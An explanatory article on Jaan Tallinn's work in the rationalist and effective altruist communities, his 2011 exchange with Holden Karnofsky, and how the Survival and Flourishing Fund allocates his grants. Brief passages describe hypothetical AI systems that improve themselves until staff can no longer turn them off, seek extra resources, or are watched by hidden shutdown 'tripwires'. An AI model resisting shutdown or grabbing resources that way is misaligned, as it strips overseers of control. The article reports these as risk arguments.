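# Jaan Tallinn's place in the effective altruism and rationalist communities

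## How Tallinn came to the two communities and what he does in them

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor who helped write the file-sharing program Kazaa and then became a founding engineer of Skype. Since about 2009 he has put much of his time and money into reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future. He found most of his collaborators in the overlapping rationalist and effective altruist communities.

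The rationalist community grew up around two blogs and focuses on better reasoning and risks from AI. According to the EA Forum, effective altruism's own discussion site, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky launched Overcoming Bias in November 2006. In early March 2009 Yudkowsky used his essays from that blog to start LessWrong, a web forum. By 2015 activity there had shrunk to a fraction of its peak. A full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017 and in 2021 became Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley nonprofit that also runs Lighthaven, a conference campus in the former Rose Garden Inn. Lightcone began as a project within the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that has taught workshops on reasoning since 2012. Yudkowsky's research organisation, originally the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is older than either blog. According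 to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, after 2012 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways to do the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the movement's main conference series, EA Global. GiveWell evaluates charities for donors, and 80,000 Hours advises people on careers. Tallinn made grants for a time through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity, and since 2019 has made them largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

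### From reader to donor

Tallinn was still at Skype, in 2007 or 2008, and looking for something to do next when he came across Yudkowsky's writing on Overcoming Bias. There were about a thousand essays, mixed in with Hanson's posts and followed by long comment threads. So he wrote software that scraped them, put them in chronological order, annotated the links and cut off each thread where Yudkowsky stopped replying. Eventually he concluded that "this man can write faster than I can read" and sent Yudkowsky a cold email. Tallinn told this story in April 2026 to the physicist Steve Hsu, who hosts the Manifold podcast.

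Tallinn and Yudkowsky met in March 2009, the month LessWrong opened, in a franchise café beside a Californian highway. At an AI safety conference around January 2015, Tallinn said that the meeting lasted four hours and convinced him that Yudkowsky's main argument, that AI will not turn out well by default, deserved to be taken seriously even though Yudkowsky belonged to neither industry nor academia. He gave a slightly different chronology to Edge, a website of conversations with scientists and technologists, saying that he started reading Yudkowsky during a lawsuit over Skype, which he dated to 2009. He probably started earlier, since he would have needed time to read a thousand essays before the March meeting.

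He was most persuaded by the idea of recursive self-improvement, which the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. A machine that is good enough at designing machines can design one that is even better at it, and the process may run too fast for anyone to step in. In Tallinn's version, as of 2018, this happens by accident in an AI lab when a system that is learning how to learn starts improving that ability, and the staff can no longer turn it off.

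Tallinn thinks his work as a programmer prepared him for this. Programmers know that computers do exactly what they are told, which is almost never what the programmer wanted. In the 2015 talk he borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a self-driving car told to reach its destination as quickly as possible arrives with its passengers covered in vomit and police helicopters behind it. Programmers also trust logic to hold across very long chains of steps. Tallinn therefore holds that if an argument is precise enough to turn into code, at least in principle, you can and should judge it independently of the people making it.

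He did look for people who could refute it. Staff of the Singularity Institute told GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area in search of a good rebuttal and had found none. They were trying to establish their credibility at the time, so they may have embellished the story a little, but it matches how Tallinn describes his habits. According to Karnofsky's notes of that February conversation (Karnofsky 2011), they also named Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel as probably their two biggest endorsers. Tallinn was already a donor by then. He told Edge that he first gave money and then began a kind of "cross-pollination", introducing existential risk groups to one another and trying to get them to coordinate.

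### The argument with GiveWell

Karnofsky had told the institute that he accepted many of its premises but doubted that it had the right team or approach. He added that a conversation with Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind. Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on 10 May 2011, joined by Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and continued by email until 24 June. The two then made the exchange public (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

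Tallinn was a major donor, but he made only a modest case for the institute. He said that he knew little of its research, that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem, and that it seemed to have enough money for what it was doing. He wanted the institute to build tools, such as "tripwires" that would shut down an AI whose behaviour strayed, without the AI being aware of them. Karnofsky compared this to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn answered that he put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and that people with a terminal disease don't wait for the ideal moment to start looking for a cure.

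In his main objection, Karnofsky described an AI that would work like Google Maps. It would take in the user's goal, predict the outcome of each possible action, rank the outcomes, display the best plan and stop. Because it would never act, he argued, nobody would need a theory of how to make it friendly. A greedy or malicious owner could do terrible things with it, but the institute's research would be no help against that.

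Tallinn raised three objections. Anyone could turn the predictor into an agent by adding a short loop that carries out its top suggestion. Its owners would be tempted to ask it how to improve its own code. He also suspected that the proposal hid all its problems in the prediction function, the one part that has to exceed human ability, since a powerful predictor facing a very hard question might seek more resources to answer it. Karnofsky replied that prediction is just calculation, and that owners would have no need to take such risks because a system able to improve itself would already be useful enough. On the temptation to owners, later developments support Tallinn. As he pointed out to Hsu in 2026, developers now use AI coding agents to build the infrastructure for training the next generation of AI.

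In his last round, Tallinn summarized Karnofsky's position as three conditions that all had to hold: the first advanced AI would be of the Google Maps kind, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to make an AI of another kind. He suggested that Karnofsky had to be at least 99% confident that all three would hold. Tallinn would give this less than 10% based on the number of conditions alone, and probably less than 1% after weighing other evidence. Karnofsky accepted the summary as close enough, but thought it even more likely that narrower AI tools would make the institute's work obsolete before any general AI arrived. Tallinn's conditions don't cover that outcome, so his low estimate doesn't refute Karnofsky's case.

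The LessWrong post *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* reports that Karnofsky appreciated Tallinn's thoughtfulness but continued to disagree with the institute. Karnofsky, a sceptical charity evaluator, had given the institute six weeks of close attention because of Tallinn's name.

### Lending a reputation

Tallinn described his role in an on-stage conversation with Nathan Labenz at EA Global San Francisco in 2018. He said that when somebody makes an argument, he looks for a "bug" in it, and if he can't find one, he gives the argument some probability of being true. If he comes to believe an argument but the people making it lack the standing to get a hearing, he lends it his own "brand", which he says he acquired as a side effect of programming. He says programming also taught him the humility this requires, because a programmer can be sure that a program will now work,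 press F5, and find that it doesn't.

Tallinn admitted on stage that the rule has an awkward consequence. As more people entered the field with arguments he couldn't fault, he came to consider a wider range of scenarios. He had begun with one, the sudden takeoff. By 2018 he also took seriously a future in which AI systems reach or pass human level without understanding their own workings. In that future there is no sudden takeoff in a lab, but humans are no longer the smartest planners on the planet. He said he missed having "one fairly crisp idea", and he had funded a project in Berkeley to reconcile the competing hypotheses.

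It is also debatable how much it means when a programmer finds no flaw in an argument. In his conversation with the institute, Karnofsky preferred to look at how people better qualified to judge its arguments had responded, and as far as he could see, they had mostly ignored them. Tallinn thinks this is the wrong test for a precise argument, but he knows that many influential people apply it, and the service he provides is to help arguments pass it.

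Tallinn was giving talks by April 2011, when he spoke at a London-area futurist meeting. *future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011), an attendee's account, describes an image from his slides in which people expect to merge with their technology, but AI approaches like an intercity train that nobody can hitch a lift on. That October he was due to speak at the Singularity Summit in New York, and by December a video of his Summit talk, "Balancing the Trichotomy: Individual vs. Society vs. Universe", was online. (Labenz remembered hearing him at a Summit event in 2010, but that date may be off by a year.) In a February 2012 talk at the University of British Columbia, *Planetary Optimization and Advanced General Intelligences*, Tallinn (2012) started further back, with evolution. It produced humans, whose technology gave them more power to shape the world than evolution had, and machines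 smarter than their makers might bring about the next such shift.

Tallinn cites the philosopher Huw Price to show that lending his reputation works. In 2011 the two shared a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen. In the Future of Life Institute's *playing with technological dominoes*, Price jokes that he thought he had better talk to a founder of Skype, and so asked him what he did these days. Tallinn said that he spent much of his time trying to get people to pay attention to the risk from AI, and that in his pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price later told the University of Cambridge that he was intrigued to hear this from "someone with his feet so firmly on the ground in the industry". If Price had already heard the arguments many times, as Tallinn says, then hearing them from Tallinn made the difference.

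Price invited Tallinn to Cambridge and introduced him to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had written a book about catastrophic risks. The three founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) there in November 2012 and presented the case for it together in a public lecture, *Existential Risk* (Price, Rees and Tallinn, 2014). The cause could now draw on Cambridge's reputation and had less need of Skype's. Tallinn jokes that the centre's main contribution has been a standard answer to the question "existential risks? says who?" In its case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, Cambridge also credits the centre's team with advising new research centres and donors and with creating a parliamentary group on future generations. Universities write these studies to present themselves favourably, but the claim about the parliamentary group can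 at least be checked.

In 2015 Tallinn said that CSER had "pretty much" taken care of the reputational problem. Three years later he was less satisfied, and told Labenz that unemployment was still the weirdest worry about AI that anyone could voice in a respectable setting. He had been trying to present AI as an environmental risk instead. Humans die within minutes if the temperature changes by a hundred degrees, he argued, and an AI has no particular reason to keep it at a level that suits us. He hoped that governments that would balk at a statement about human rights, especially China's, could support this framing.

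Tallinn told the 2015 audience that he also invested in AI startups such as DeepMind and Vicarious so that he could "hang around in their kitchen" and talk about safety. He took it as a sign of success that both companies had signed an open letter on safe AI. Signing a letter is easy for a company, so this is weak evidence that his talks changed anything.

### What he told effective altruists about giving

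Tallinn also told Labenz that the organisations he supports are almost entirely nonprofits. He reasoned, as a programmer, that a system with two optimisation targets will not be great at either, so a company that wants to do good and make a profit has to trade one against the other. He extended this to companies that hope to do fundamental AI research and then turn the results into a commercial advantage, which he said "almost never works". Anthropic now looks like a counterexample, since it is roughly this kind of company and has become one of the leading AI developers. Tallinn led its first funding round a few years after making the remark. He told Hsu that he turned down a seat on its board because he saw a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute, another existential risk organisation that he co-founded.

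With nonprofits, he starts by giving seed money to smart people who share his aims and want to work on existential risk, and he gives more if they stay around and become productive. He had backed between 10 and 20 organisations and projects this way over about ten years, and from 2017 he set out to scale up his giving, with BERI helping to "institutionalize" him. He explained, only half joking, that he thinks the human economy quite likely won't survive the arrival of human-level AI, and that there is no point in having a lot of money left when money stops meaning anything.

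Tallinn said it might help if more donors joined him in supporting BERI, since his own share of its funding would otherwise grow too large. For advice on what else people could do, he referred the audience to 80,000 Hours, which he expected to give better advice than he could.

### Meetups, posts and comments

Tallinn appeared at EA Global again in 2020. He also took questions at an online meetup for readers of Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that many rationalists read. One listener couldn't work out the full structure of the funding pipeline he had talked about, and afterwards asked for a public description of it.

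Since then he has taken part mostly in writing. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, he announced a page setting out his giving policies and a commitment for 2020 to 2024. Every April or May from 2021 to 2025, he reported on the year before in a LessWrong post. The posts are short and, like his emails, all in lower case. His answers to readers' questions in the comments are often more interesting. Under the last post, a reader asked whether he had an endgame for his giving, given his expectations about AI. Tallinn (2025) replied that he had no plan, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on". Another reader asked why a European gives so much in America. He cited better options and some path dependency, because when he got interested, almost everyone who knew anything about AI safety lived in the Bay Area, apart from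 a few people in Oxford.

He also argues with critics there. When one told him that investing in an AI company signals approval of it, he agreed, and said this had given him enough pause when he invested in Anthropic that he discussed it on a call with Yudkowsky. But it still wasn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined. When the same critic complained that his published funding priorities were too soft, he replied that the page badly needed an update and that he had forwarded the criticism to the people drafting it.

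Hsu interviewed him in April 2026 in the podcast studio on the Lighthaven campus. He was visiting, as he doesn't live in the Bay Area, and told Hsu that things at the AI companies now move too fast to follow unless you are in town.

### Effective altruist, rationalist or neither

In their introduction to the 2018 conversation, the organisers say Tallinn "has been an effective altruist for many years". His biographies for EA Global 2020 and the Slate Star Codex meetup list Skype, Kazaa and the organisations he co-founded, and the EA Forum's page about him describes him only as an "Estonian investor and philanthropist".

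Tallinn did not call himself an effective altruist or a rationalist in his 2015 talk, in the 2018 conversation or with Hsu in 2026. In 2015 he spoke of "myself and many others (not to mention the entire effective altruism movement!)" as working to bring resources to the field, which leaves open whether he is part of the movement. At EA Global he counted the movement's growth among the things that had gone well. He does place himself in the "x-risk community", or the existential risk "ecosystem".

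His reasoning, however, is close to textbook effective altruism. He told Edge that he is "a convinced consequentialist", someone who judges actions by their results, and that he looks for where his marginal impact will be highest. He said that inequality and global warming matter, but that he couldn't have made a significant difference to either, whereas hardly anyone was working on existential risk. He is evidently close to the rationalists too, whether or not he uses the label, since he built his own software to read Yudkowsky's writing in order. In 2026 he said that he still respected Yudkowsky and had never seen him be completely wrong.

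Tallinn told Hsu that he "tries to catalyze positive things" but does not coordinate anything behind the scenes, and that he can't force an AI company to do something it doesn't want to do. He also thinks that the self-selected people in AI safety are too far from the median person, and that the field would benefit from a broader coalition.

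## How Tallinn's grants are decided

BERI was the first step in "institutionalizing" Tallinn's giving. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had co-founded BERI and CFAR and worked as a research fellow at MIRI, then set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) with Tallinn's support. According to SFF, it started in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million from BERI, which had received the money from Tallinn. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* puts the fund's first round, at the end of that year, at $2.01 million, so SFF in effect began by distributing money Tallinn had already given to BERI. BERI has since become an ordinary applicant, and in 2024 SFF recommended $126,000 for it.

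SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications, finds people to evaluate them and recommends grants, but the donors decide what to pay.

### A pledge tied to ether

Tallinn also promised to give a minimum amount each year from 2020 to 2024, set at 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. This protects the giver in a crash, because anyone who holds 20,000 ether can cover the pledge even by selling at the year's lowest price. Recipients carry the risk instead, since a new low lasting a single day reduces the minimum for the whole year.

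In 2021 the low was $718.11, so he owed 20,000 times that, or about $14.4 million. In his yearly report on LessWrong, he reported giving $22 million. In 2024 the low was $2,100, which made the minimum $42 million, and he gave $51 million.

The pledge ended with 2024, but Tallinn's giving through SFF kept growing. He was the only funder of the main round in both 2024 and 2025. The 2024 round came to $19.86 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives $34.92 million for the 2025 round.

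### From application to grant

SFF's main method is the S-process, short for "simulation process", which Critch helped develop. It uses a computer to turn several people's judgements into grant amounts.

An applicant's form goes first to a group of "speculators" chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser. Each speculator has a budget and can approve funding right away. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined when the programme was new, wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charities as he saw fit.

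A speculation grant is also the usual way into the main round. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and has taken part in four rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), gives the 2024 threshold as $10,000 in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024). Recommenders can admit an applicant without such a grant, but SFF says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. The grant is an advance, which SFF subtracts from the amount recommended in the main round. If that amount is smaller than the advance, the applicant keeps the difference. Speculators get their budgets refilled, sometimes with a bonus, if the recommenders like their choices, so they have an incentive to anticipate the recommenders' taste.

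The recommenders, twelve in both 2024 and 2025, read the applications, interview some applicants and hold three or four three-hour meetings. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant rather than voting yes or no. The curve shows how the value of the next dollar depends on how much the applicant has already received. For example, the first $100,000 might keep a small team going, while the fifth $100,000 might add very little.

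The shape of these curves affects how much applicants gain by asking for more. In 2021 recommenders could set only the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money became useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between. As a result, Mowshowitz explains, an applicant who asked for $500,000 almost automatically had an easier time getting the first $100,000. By 2024 recommenders could build the curve from straight segments, so they could mark the first $100,000 as urgent and everything after it as nearly worthless. He thinks asking for more still helps, but less than it did, and he deliberately marked down requests that looked inflated. He was partly responsible for those requests, because he had explained in public after his first round that the process rewarded large ones.

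Tallinn also draws curves, which show how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar. These curves determine the recommenders' budgets. The computer then goes through the recommenders in turn, allocating $1,000 from each one's budget to the applicant for whom the next dollar is worth most by that recommender's own curves, given what everyone has allocated so far. This continues until the budgets run out. Tallinn can then adjust the final amounts and make grants that the process didn't recommend. The Survival and Flourishing Fund included one such grant, from Tallinn to MIT, in its total for the second round of 2023.

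### An invented example

Suppose Ann and Ben are the only recommenders, and a journal, a lab and a workshop have applied. Under Tallinn's curves, Ann has $40,000 to direct and Ben has $30,000. To keep the example short, they hand out $10,000 at a time. The table shows how much each of them values giving an applicant its first $10,000, its second $10,000 and so on.

| | Journal | Lab | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
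| Ann | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Ben | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 5, 4 |

Ann gives her first $10,000 to the journal, which she values at 10, and Ben gives his to the workshop, which he values at 9. They do the same with their second $10,000, which Ann values at 8 for the journal and Ben at 7 for the workshop. Ann values another $10,000 for the journal at 6 but the lab's first $10,000 at 7, so she gives her third $10,000 to the lab. Ben gives his last $10,000 to the workshop. Ann gives her last $10,000 to the journal, because she values that at 6 and a second $10,000 for the lab at 5. The journal and the workshop end up with $30,000 each and the lab with $10,000.

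The workshop did well even though Ann considers it worthless. If Ann and Ben had averaged their values and spent the $70,000 on whatever ranked highest, the workshop would have received $20,000 and the journal $40,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does add such an average, as a simulated extra recommender called the "synthetic mean recommender", but in 2025 it directed only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended. SFF says it designed the process to favour things that at least one recommender is excited about. That year at least two recommenders publicly disowned a grant to the company Ovelle Bio, which was still recommended for $667,000.

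Tallinn can change the size of the grants without having an opinion on any applicant. If he shifts $10,000 of budget from Ann to Ben, the journal's grant drops to $20,000 and the workshop's rises to $40,000.

### Three tracks and a matching scheme

Since 2024 SFF has divided the recommenders into three panels, with six on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track and three on the Fairness Track. The Freedom Track is for work on ways to keep AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track is for work on using AI to empower the disempowered. Applicants can flag applications for the two smaller panels, but every recommender may fund any eligible application.

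Mowshowitz, who was on the Freedom Track, asked at the first session how much weight to give to freedom, and was told to give it some, but not to the exclusion of everything else. He thought few applications made a strong case for advancing freedom, so he moved those up and otherwise funded what he thought best. His main complaint was that the arrangement cut him off from nine of the other eleven recommenders, which made it hard to divide up the work.

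In 2025 the tracks' grants had even less to do with their themes. SFF had expected the Freedom Track's three recommenders to direct $2–4 million, but they directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the Main Track's six, who directed $14.97 million. Applications aimed at freedom alone received only $1.11 million. The Fairness Track's recommenders directed $1.8 million, less than planned. Tallinn's curves set the budgets, so the most likely explanation is that he especially valued the judgement of the Freedom Track's recommenders.

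SFF also introduced matching pledges in 2025. The applicant chooses a deadline and a rate, between 25 cents and $4 from Tallinn for every outside dollar, and receives the money only as outside donations come in. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose a rate of three to one for its $270,000, so it had to raise $90,000. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose 25 cents on the dollar for its $696,000, so it had to raise almost $2.8 million. Applicants have a reason to accept a low rate, because the algorithm counts the outside money as part of the benefit and evaluates them more favorably. Matching pledges made up about $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations.

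SFF hopes that the scheme will bring in other donors and make organisations less dependent on SFF, but some recommenders may not understand how it works. In the post *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 recommender complained that SFF had explained the details only at the very end, and guessed that several colleagues had left the settings at their default values.

### Grants that nobody applied for

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page describes a second channel for grants, which SFF created in 2024. Tallinn discusses possible grants with two SFF advisers, Critch and the software engineer Eric Rogstad, and with two to five anonymous voters, who approve or reject each grant. The committee approaches people whose work it wants to support, or proposes projects to them, and does not take applications.

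Despite its modest name, the committee handles a large part of Tallinn's giving. Its published grants for 2024 total about $16.5 million, nearly as much as that year's main round. The largest was $4 million for MILA, an AI research institute in Montreal, and the Signal Foundation, which develops the messaging app, received $1 million. The committee also made Mowshowitz an "unconditional gift" of $200,000. It publishes only the recipient, the amount and a short statement of purpose for each grant, whereas a main round leaves a record of which track recommended each one.

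### Who the recommenders are

SFF and its funders draw up a list of potential recommenders, and SFF invites people from it. In 2024 the named recommenders included Scott Alexander, the blogger whose readers had hosted Tallinn at their online meetup, and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. In 2025 they included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares of MIRI, as well as Nathan Labenz, who had interviewed Tallinn on stage at EA Global. Some recommenders stay anonymous, including three of the twelve in 2025.

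Many of these recommenders know the applicants, and some work for one. In the second round of 2021, recommenders declared their conflicts of interest at the first meeting, and the group voted on each conflict. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not join the discussion or fund the applicant. Mowshowitz had to stand aside on Lightcone that year and thought this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money. The rule has a limited effect, though, because an applicant needs only one enthusiastic recommender, and those without a conflict can still fund it.

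The 2025 recommendation for MIRI came to $1,607,000, made up of $215,000 in speculation grants and a matching pledge of $1,392,000. Only $46,000 of this came from the Main Track, where MIRI's Bourgon and Soares sat. The other $1,561,000 came from the Freedom Track, whose members were Mowshowitz, the AI ethicist Nell Watson and one anonymous recommender. This is what one would expect if Bourgon and Soares had stood aside. The other recommenders may still have favored MIRI because they knew its leaders, but MIRI is well known enough in this field that they would have had an opinion of it anyway.

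Mowshowitz received his gift from Tallinn in the year he first served on the Freedom Track, and he served again in 2025. The 2021 rules dealt with ties between recommenders and applicants, but his tie was to the funder. It is hard to see what Tallinn could have wanted in return, since a recommender's job is to spend Tallinn's money. Still, the gift is relevant to readers of Mowshowitz's generally favourable accounts of SFF.

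Those accounts openly describe how much the process relies on personal acquaintance. In 2024 Mowshowitz had well over 100 applications to review, and roughly $1 million depended on his decisions alone. He read most of them once and moved on. Even the applicants he looked into most closely usually got only 30 to 60 minutes on the phone. He was most confident when someone he trusted was running the project or vouching for it, or when he could check an accomplishment himself. He asked himself whether this creates a problem of insiders versus outsiders, answered "Oh, hell yes", and said he didn't know how to fix it under this structure. He told outsiders to apply anyway, because applying takes little effort compared with the money it might bring in.

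The effective altruism movement has benefited from this, though it has no formal tie to SFF. By Mowshowitz's count, organisations with explicit EA branding (he included Lightcone) received most of the money in the second round of 2021. Most of the other recommenders thought in the movement's terms, and reputations within the movement influenced them.

However, insiders know things that would take a stranger weeks to find out. *SFF is very suboptimal* argues that the recommenders know too little. Many of them had never made grants before and lacked information that professional grantmakers have, and nobody at SFF is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. These criticisms are compatible, since people who are short of time and information will fall back on whom they know. SFF asks recommenders for 30 hours of work. In 2026 they had about 200 applications, up from about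 120 a year earlier, which left about nine minutes for each. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that develops SFF's software, replied that recommenders only had to skim most of these and form an opinion on 50. That would leave at most 36 minutes for each of the 50, and less once meetings are counted.

The same post defends the basic idea. In an ordinary foundation, the donor hands power to staff whose views may drift from the donor's. Under the S-process, several people with different outlooks compete for Tallinn's trust in every round, and he can cut anyone's budget at the end. The author guessed that SFF's grants probably achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money. Changing the recommenders every year also limits how long any one circle can dominate, although Tallinn still has a say in who gets invited.

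### The 2026 main round

For 2026, SFF expected the Main Track to distribute $10–20 million and the two smaller tracks $2–4 million each, or $14–28 million altogether. It named Tallinn as the funder in its call for applications. By the time SFF announced the results, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had joined as a second funder and the total had reached $63.64 million.

SFF usually exceeds its estimates, though not by this much. It sets the total budget only at the end of a round, so the estimate doesn't cap it.

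| Round | Estimate ($M) | Total ($M) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, fourth quarter | 1–2 | 2.01 |
| 2020, first half | 0.8–1.5 | 1.82 |
| 2020, second half | 2.5–3 | 3.63 |
| 2021, first half | 9–10 | 9.76 |
| 2021, second half | 8–12 | 9.61 |
| 2022, first half | 5–10 | 8.06 |
| 2022, second half | 8 | 10 |
| 2023, first half | 10 | 21 |
| 2023, second half | 9–21 | 21.29 |
| 2024 | 5–15 | 19.86 |
| 2025 | 10–20 | 34.92 |
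| 2026 | 14–28 | 63.64 |

Moskovitz accounts for most of the jump. The individual grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund add up to about $29 million from him and about $34 million from Tallinn, including $9 million in matching pledges. Tallinn's share alone would have exceeded the top of the estimate by about $6 million, but it was about the same size as the whole 2025 round. The recommenders easily found uses for the extra money. Before the results came out, Mowshowitz wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he would have been happy to see his choices receive vastly more than the round was going to have.

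Moskovitz took part in about 70 of some 115 grants, always alongside Tallinn, and their shares varied widely. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, was to get $31,000 from Tallinn and $896,000 from Moskovitz. PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, was to get $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz.

Other donors had joined Tallinn before Moskovitz did. By Mowshowitz's account, the second round of 2021 had other funders, though Tallinn was the largest. Moskovitz already had a large grantmaking organisation of his own, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has arranged more than a billion dollars of his grants, so it is less clear why he joined SFF as well.

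He was, however, trying out the S-process elsewhere that same summer. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, announced a platform of the same name that opens the method to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. He listed about $5 million from Moskovitz for the first round, with another $10 million over the first year if that went well. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders matched it. Each funder on the platform chooses which evaluators to trust, and funders who want the same grant split its cost in proportion to their budgets. Lightcone Commons has since decided its first round.

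## What he has given and lent to community institutions

Lightcone Infrastructure has received more money from Tallinn through SFF than any other institution in the two communities. It also owes one of his companies about $20 million for the Lighthaven campus. Lightcone helped build the software that SFF uses to allocate his money.

### Grants to LessWrong, Lightcone and CFAR

The table totals the general-support grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists, in thousands of dollars, with LessWrong and Lightcone in one column group and CFAR in the other. These are recommended amounts, and what donors paid may differ. "SFF" means the fund's own account, which started with Tallinn's money.

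| Year | Lightcone: Tallinn | Lightcone: his matching pledges | Lightcone: SFF | Lightcone: other donors | CFAR: Tallinn | CFAR: SFF | CFAR: other donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | – | 260 | – | – | 260 | – |
| 2020 | 110 | – | 290 | 30 | 19 | 212 | 23 |
| 2021 | 1,435 | – | – | 500 | 1,207 | – | – |
| 2022 | 1,000 | – | – | – | 450 | – | – |
| 2023 | 2,143 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
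| 2024 | 2,234 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2025 | 661 | 650 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2026 | 178 | 493 | – | 3,011 | 5 | – | – |
| Total | 7,761 | 1,143 | 550 | 3,541 | 1,681 | 472 | 23 |

The other donors were the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb in 2020, the Casey and Family Foundation in 2021 and Dustin Moskovitz in 2026. SFF's list starts in 2019 and doesn't cover everything Tallinn has given since. For 2021, for example, the grants in his name total $18.4 million, but he reported $22 million.

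The largest single grants to Lightcone in Tallinn's name were $1,733,000 in the first half of 2023 and $1,720,000 in 2024. The second came from the Initiative Committee, while Lightcone received only $513,500 from that year's main round. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from late 2024, about half of SFF's recommenders usually have to recuse themselves when Lightcone applies, because they are friends with its staff. The committee's grants can make up for those recusals, whether or not Tallinn intended them to. The table omits another $200,000 that the committee gave Lightcone for work on computer chips with built-in controls.

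Adding up these grants by receiving charity greatly overstates how much was meant for CFAR. CFAR is listed as the receiving charity for $8.7 million of grants in Tallinn's name, but only $1.7 million of that was for CFAR itself. The rest was for LessWrong, Lightcone and smaller projects, including $140,000 for rationality meetups in 2022. CFAR received Lightcone's money because Lightcone was legally a CFAR project for years. Habryka later set up a separate charity, and Lightcone Infrastructure told donors on Manifund, a site where projects raise money, that many of the staff would move to the new charity with him.

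Lightcone now does the same for others. In 2025 it was the receiving charity for $1.2 million of Tallinn's grants to two researchers and two outside projects, nearly twice the $661,000 he was to give Lightcone itself.

### Why CFAR's grants shrank

CFAR's grants from Tallinn peaked at $1,207,000 in 2021 and fell to $450,000 the next year. SFF then lists none until 2026, when it recommended $5,000. SFF publishes the amounts without reasons. In a year with no grant, CFAR may not have applied, or the recommenders may have turned it down.

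Donors may have decided that LessWrong was better value than CFAR. In a 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked people doing work it valued what had helped them get there. It estimated that LessWrong had cost about $46 per point of impact and CFAR about $273. Lightcone reprints these figures, which help its case, in its appeals. The timing fits this explanation poorly, since CFAR's largest grant came a year after the survey. Lightcone's departure doesn't explain the drop in CFAR's grants either, because SFF had listed LessWrong's grants separately since 2019.

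Some of CFAR's bad years, though hardly all of them, could simply reflect SFF's use of new recommenders in each round, which can make an organisation's income from SFF vary widely even if its work stays the same. MIRI's income from SFF has also varied. SFF recommended $823,000 for it from Tallinn in 2020, nothing for the next three years, $54,000 in 2024, $1.6 million in 2025 (described earlier), and nothing in 2026.

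The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) has few obvious replacements for this money. Its *Official Records* page reports 975 donors since 2012 but names only MIRI, SFF and Tallinn under recent grants.

### The loan for Lighthaven

Lightcone bought the Rose Garden Inn on 4 November 2022 for $16.5 million. Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company that Tallinn owns, lent the purchase price and about $3.5 million for renovation. A week after the purchase, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy, which ended the FTX Future Fund, one of Lightcone's main donors.

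Few people seem to have known who Slimrock was. One forum user found the company in Alameda County's property records and asked about it in *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd*, but nobody replied. Lightcone did name Tallinn as the lender in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, an EA Forum exchange, saying it owed him "~$16MM-or-a-hotel" at some point in the future. A reader followed up with *Out of curiosity, what else does Lightcone spend $ on?* and learned that the purchase loan and the construction loan were one transaction.

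"Or a hotel" is a fair summary because the loan is secured, so Slimrock can take the property if Lightcone stops paying. The county records also list an assignment of rents, which normally lets a lender collect a building's rental income after a default.

Lightcone owes $1 million in interest every November, which is 5% of $20 million and pays off none of the debt. In its December 2025 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that its campus, Lighthaven, had taken in about $3.2 million that year and spent $3.6 million, including that year's interest. Without the interest, the campus would have had a surplus of about $600,000. Lightcone has applied for an exemption from roughly $300,000 a year in property tax, but even with the exemption, the campus would have lost about $100,000 that year.

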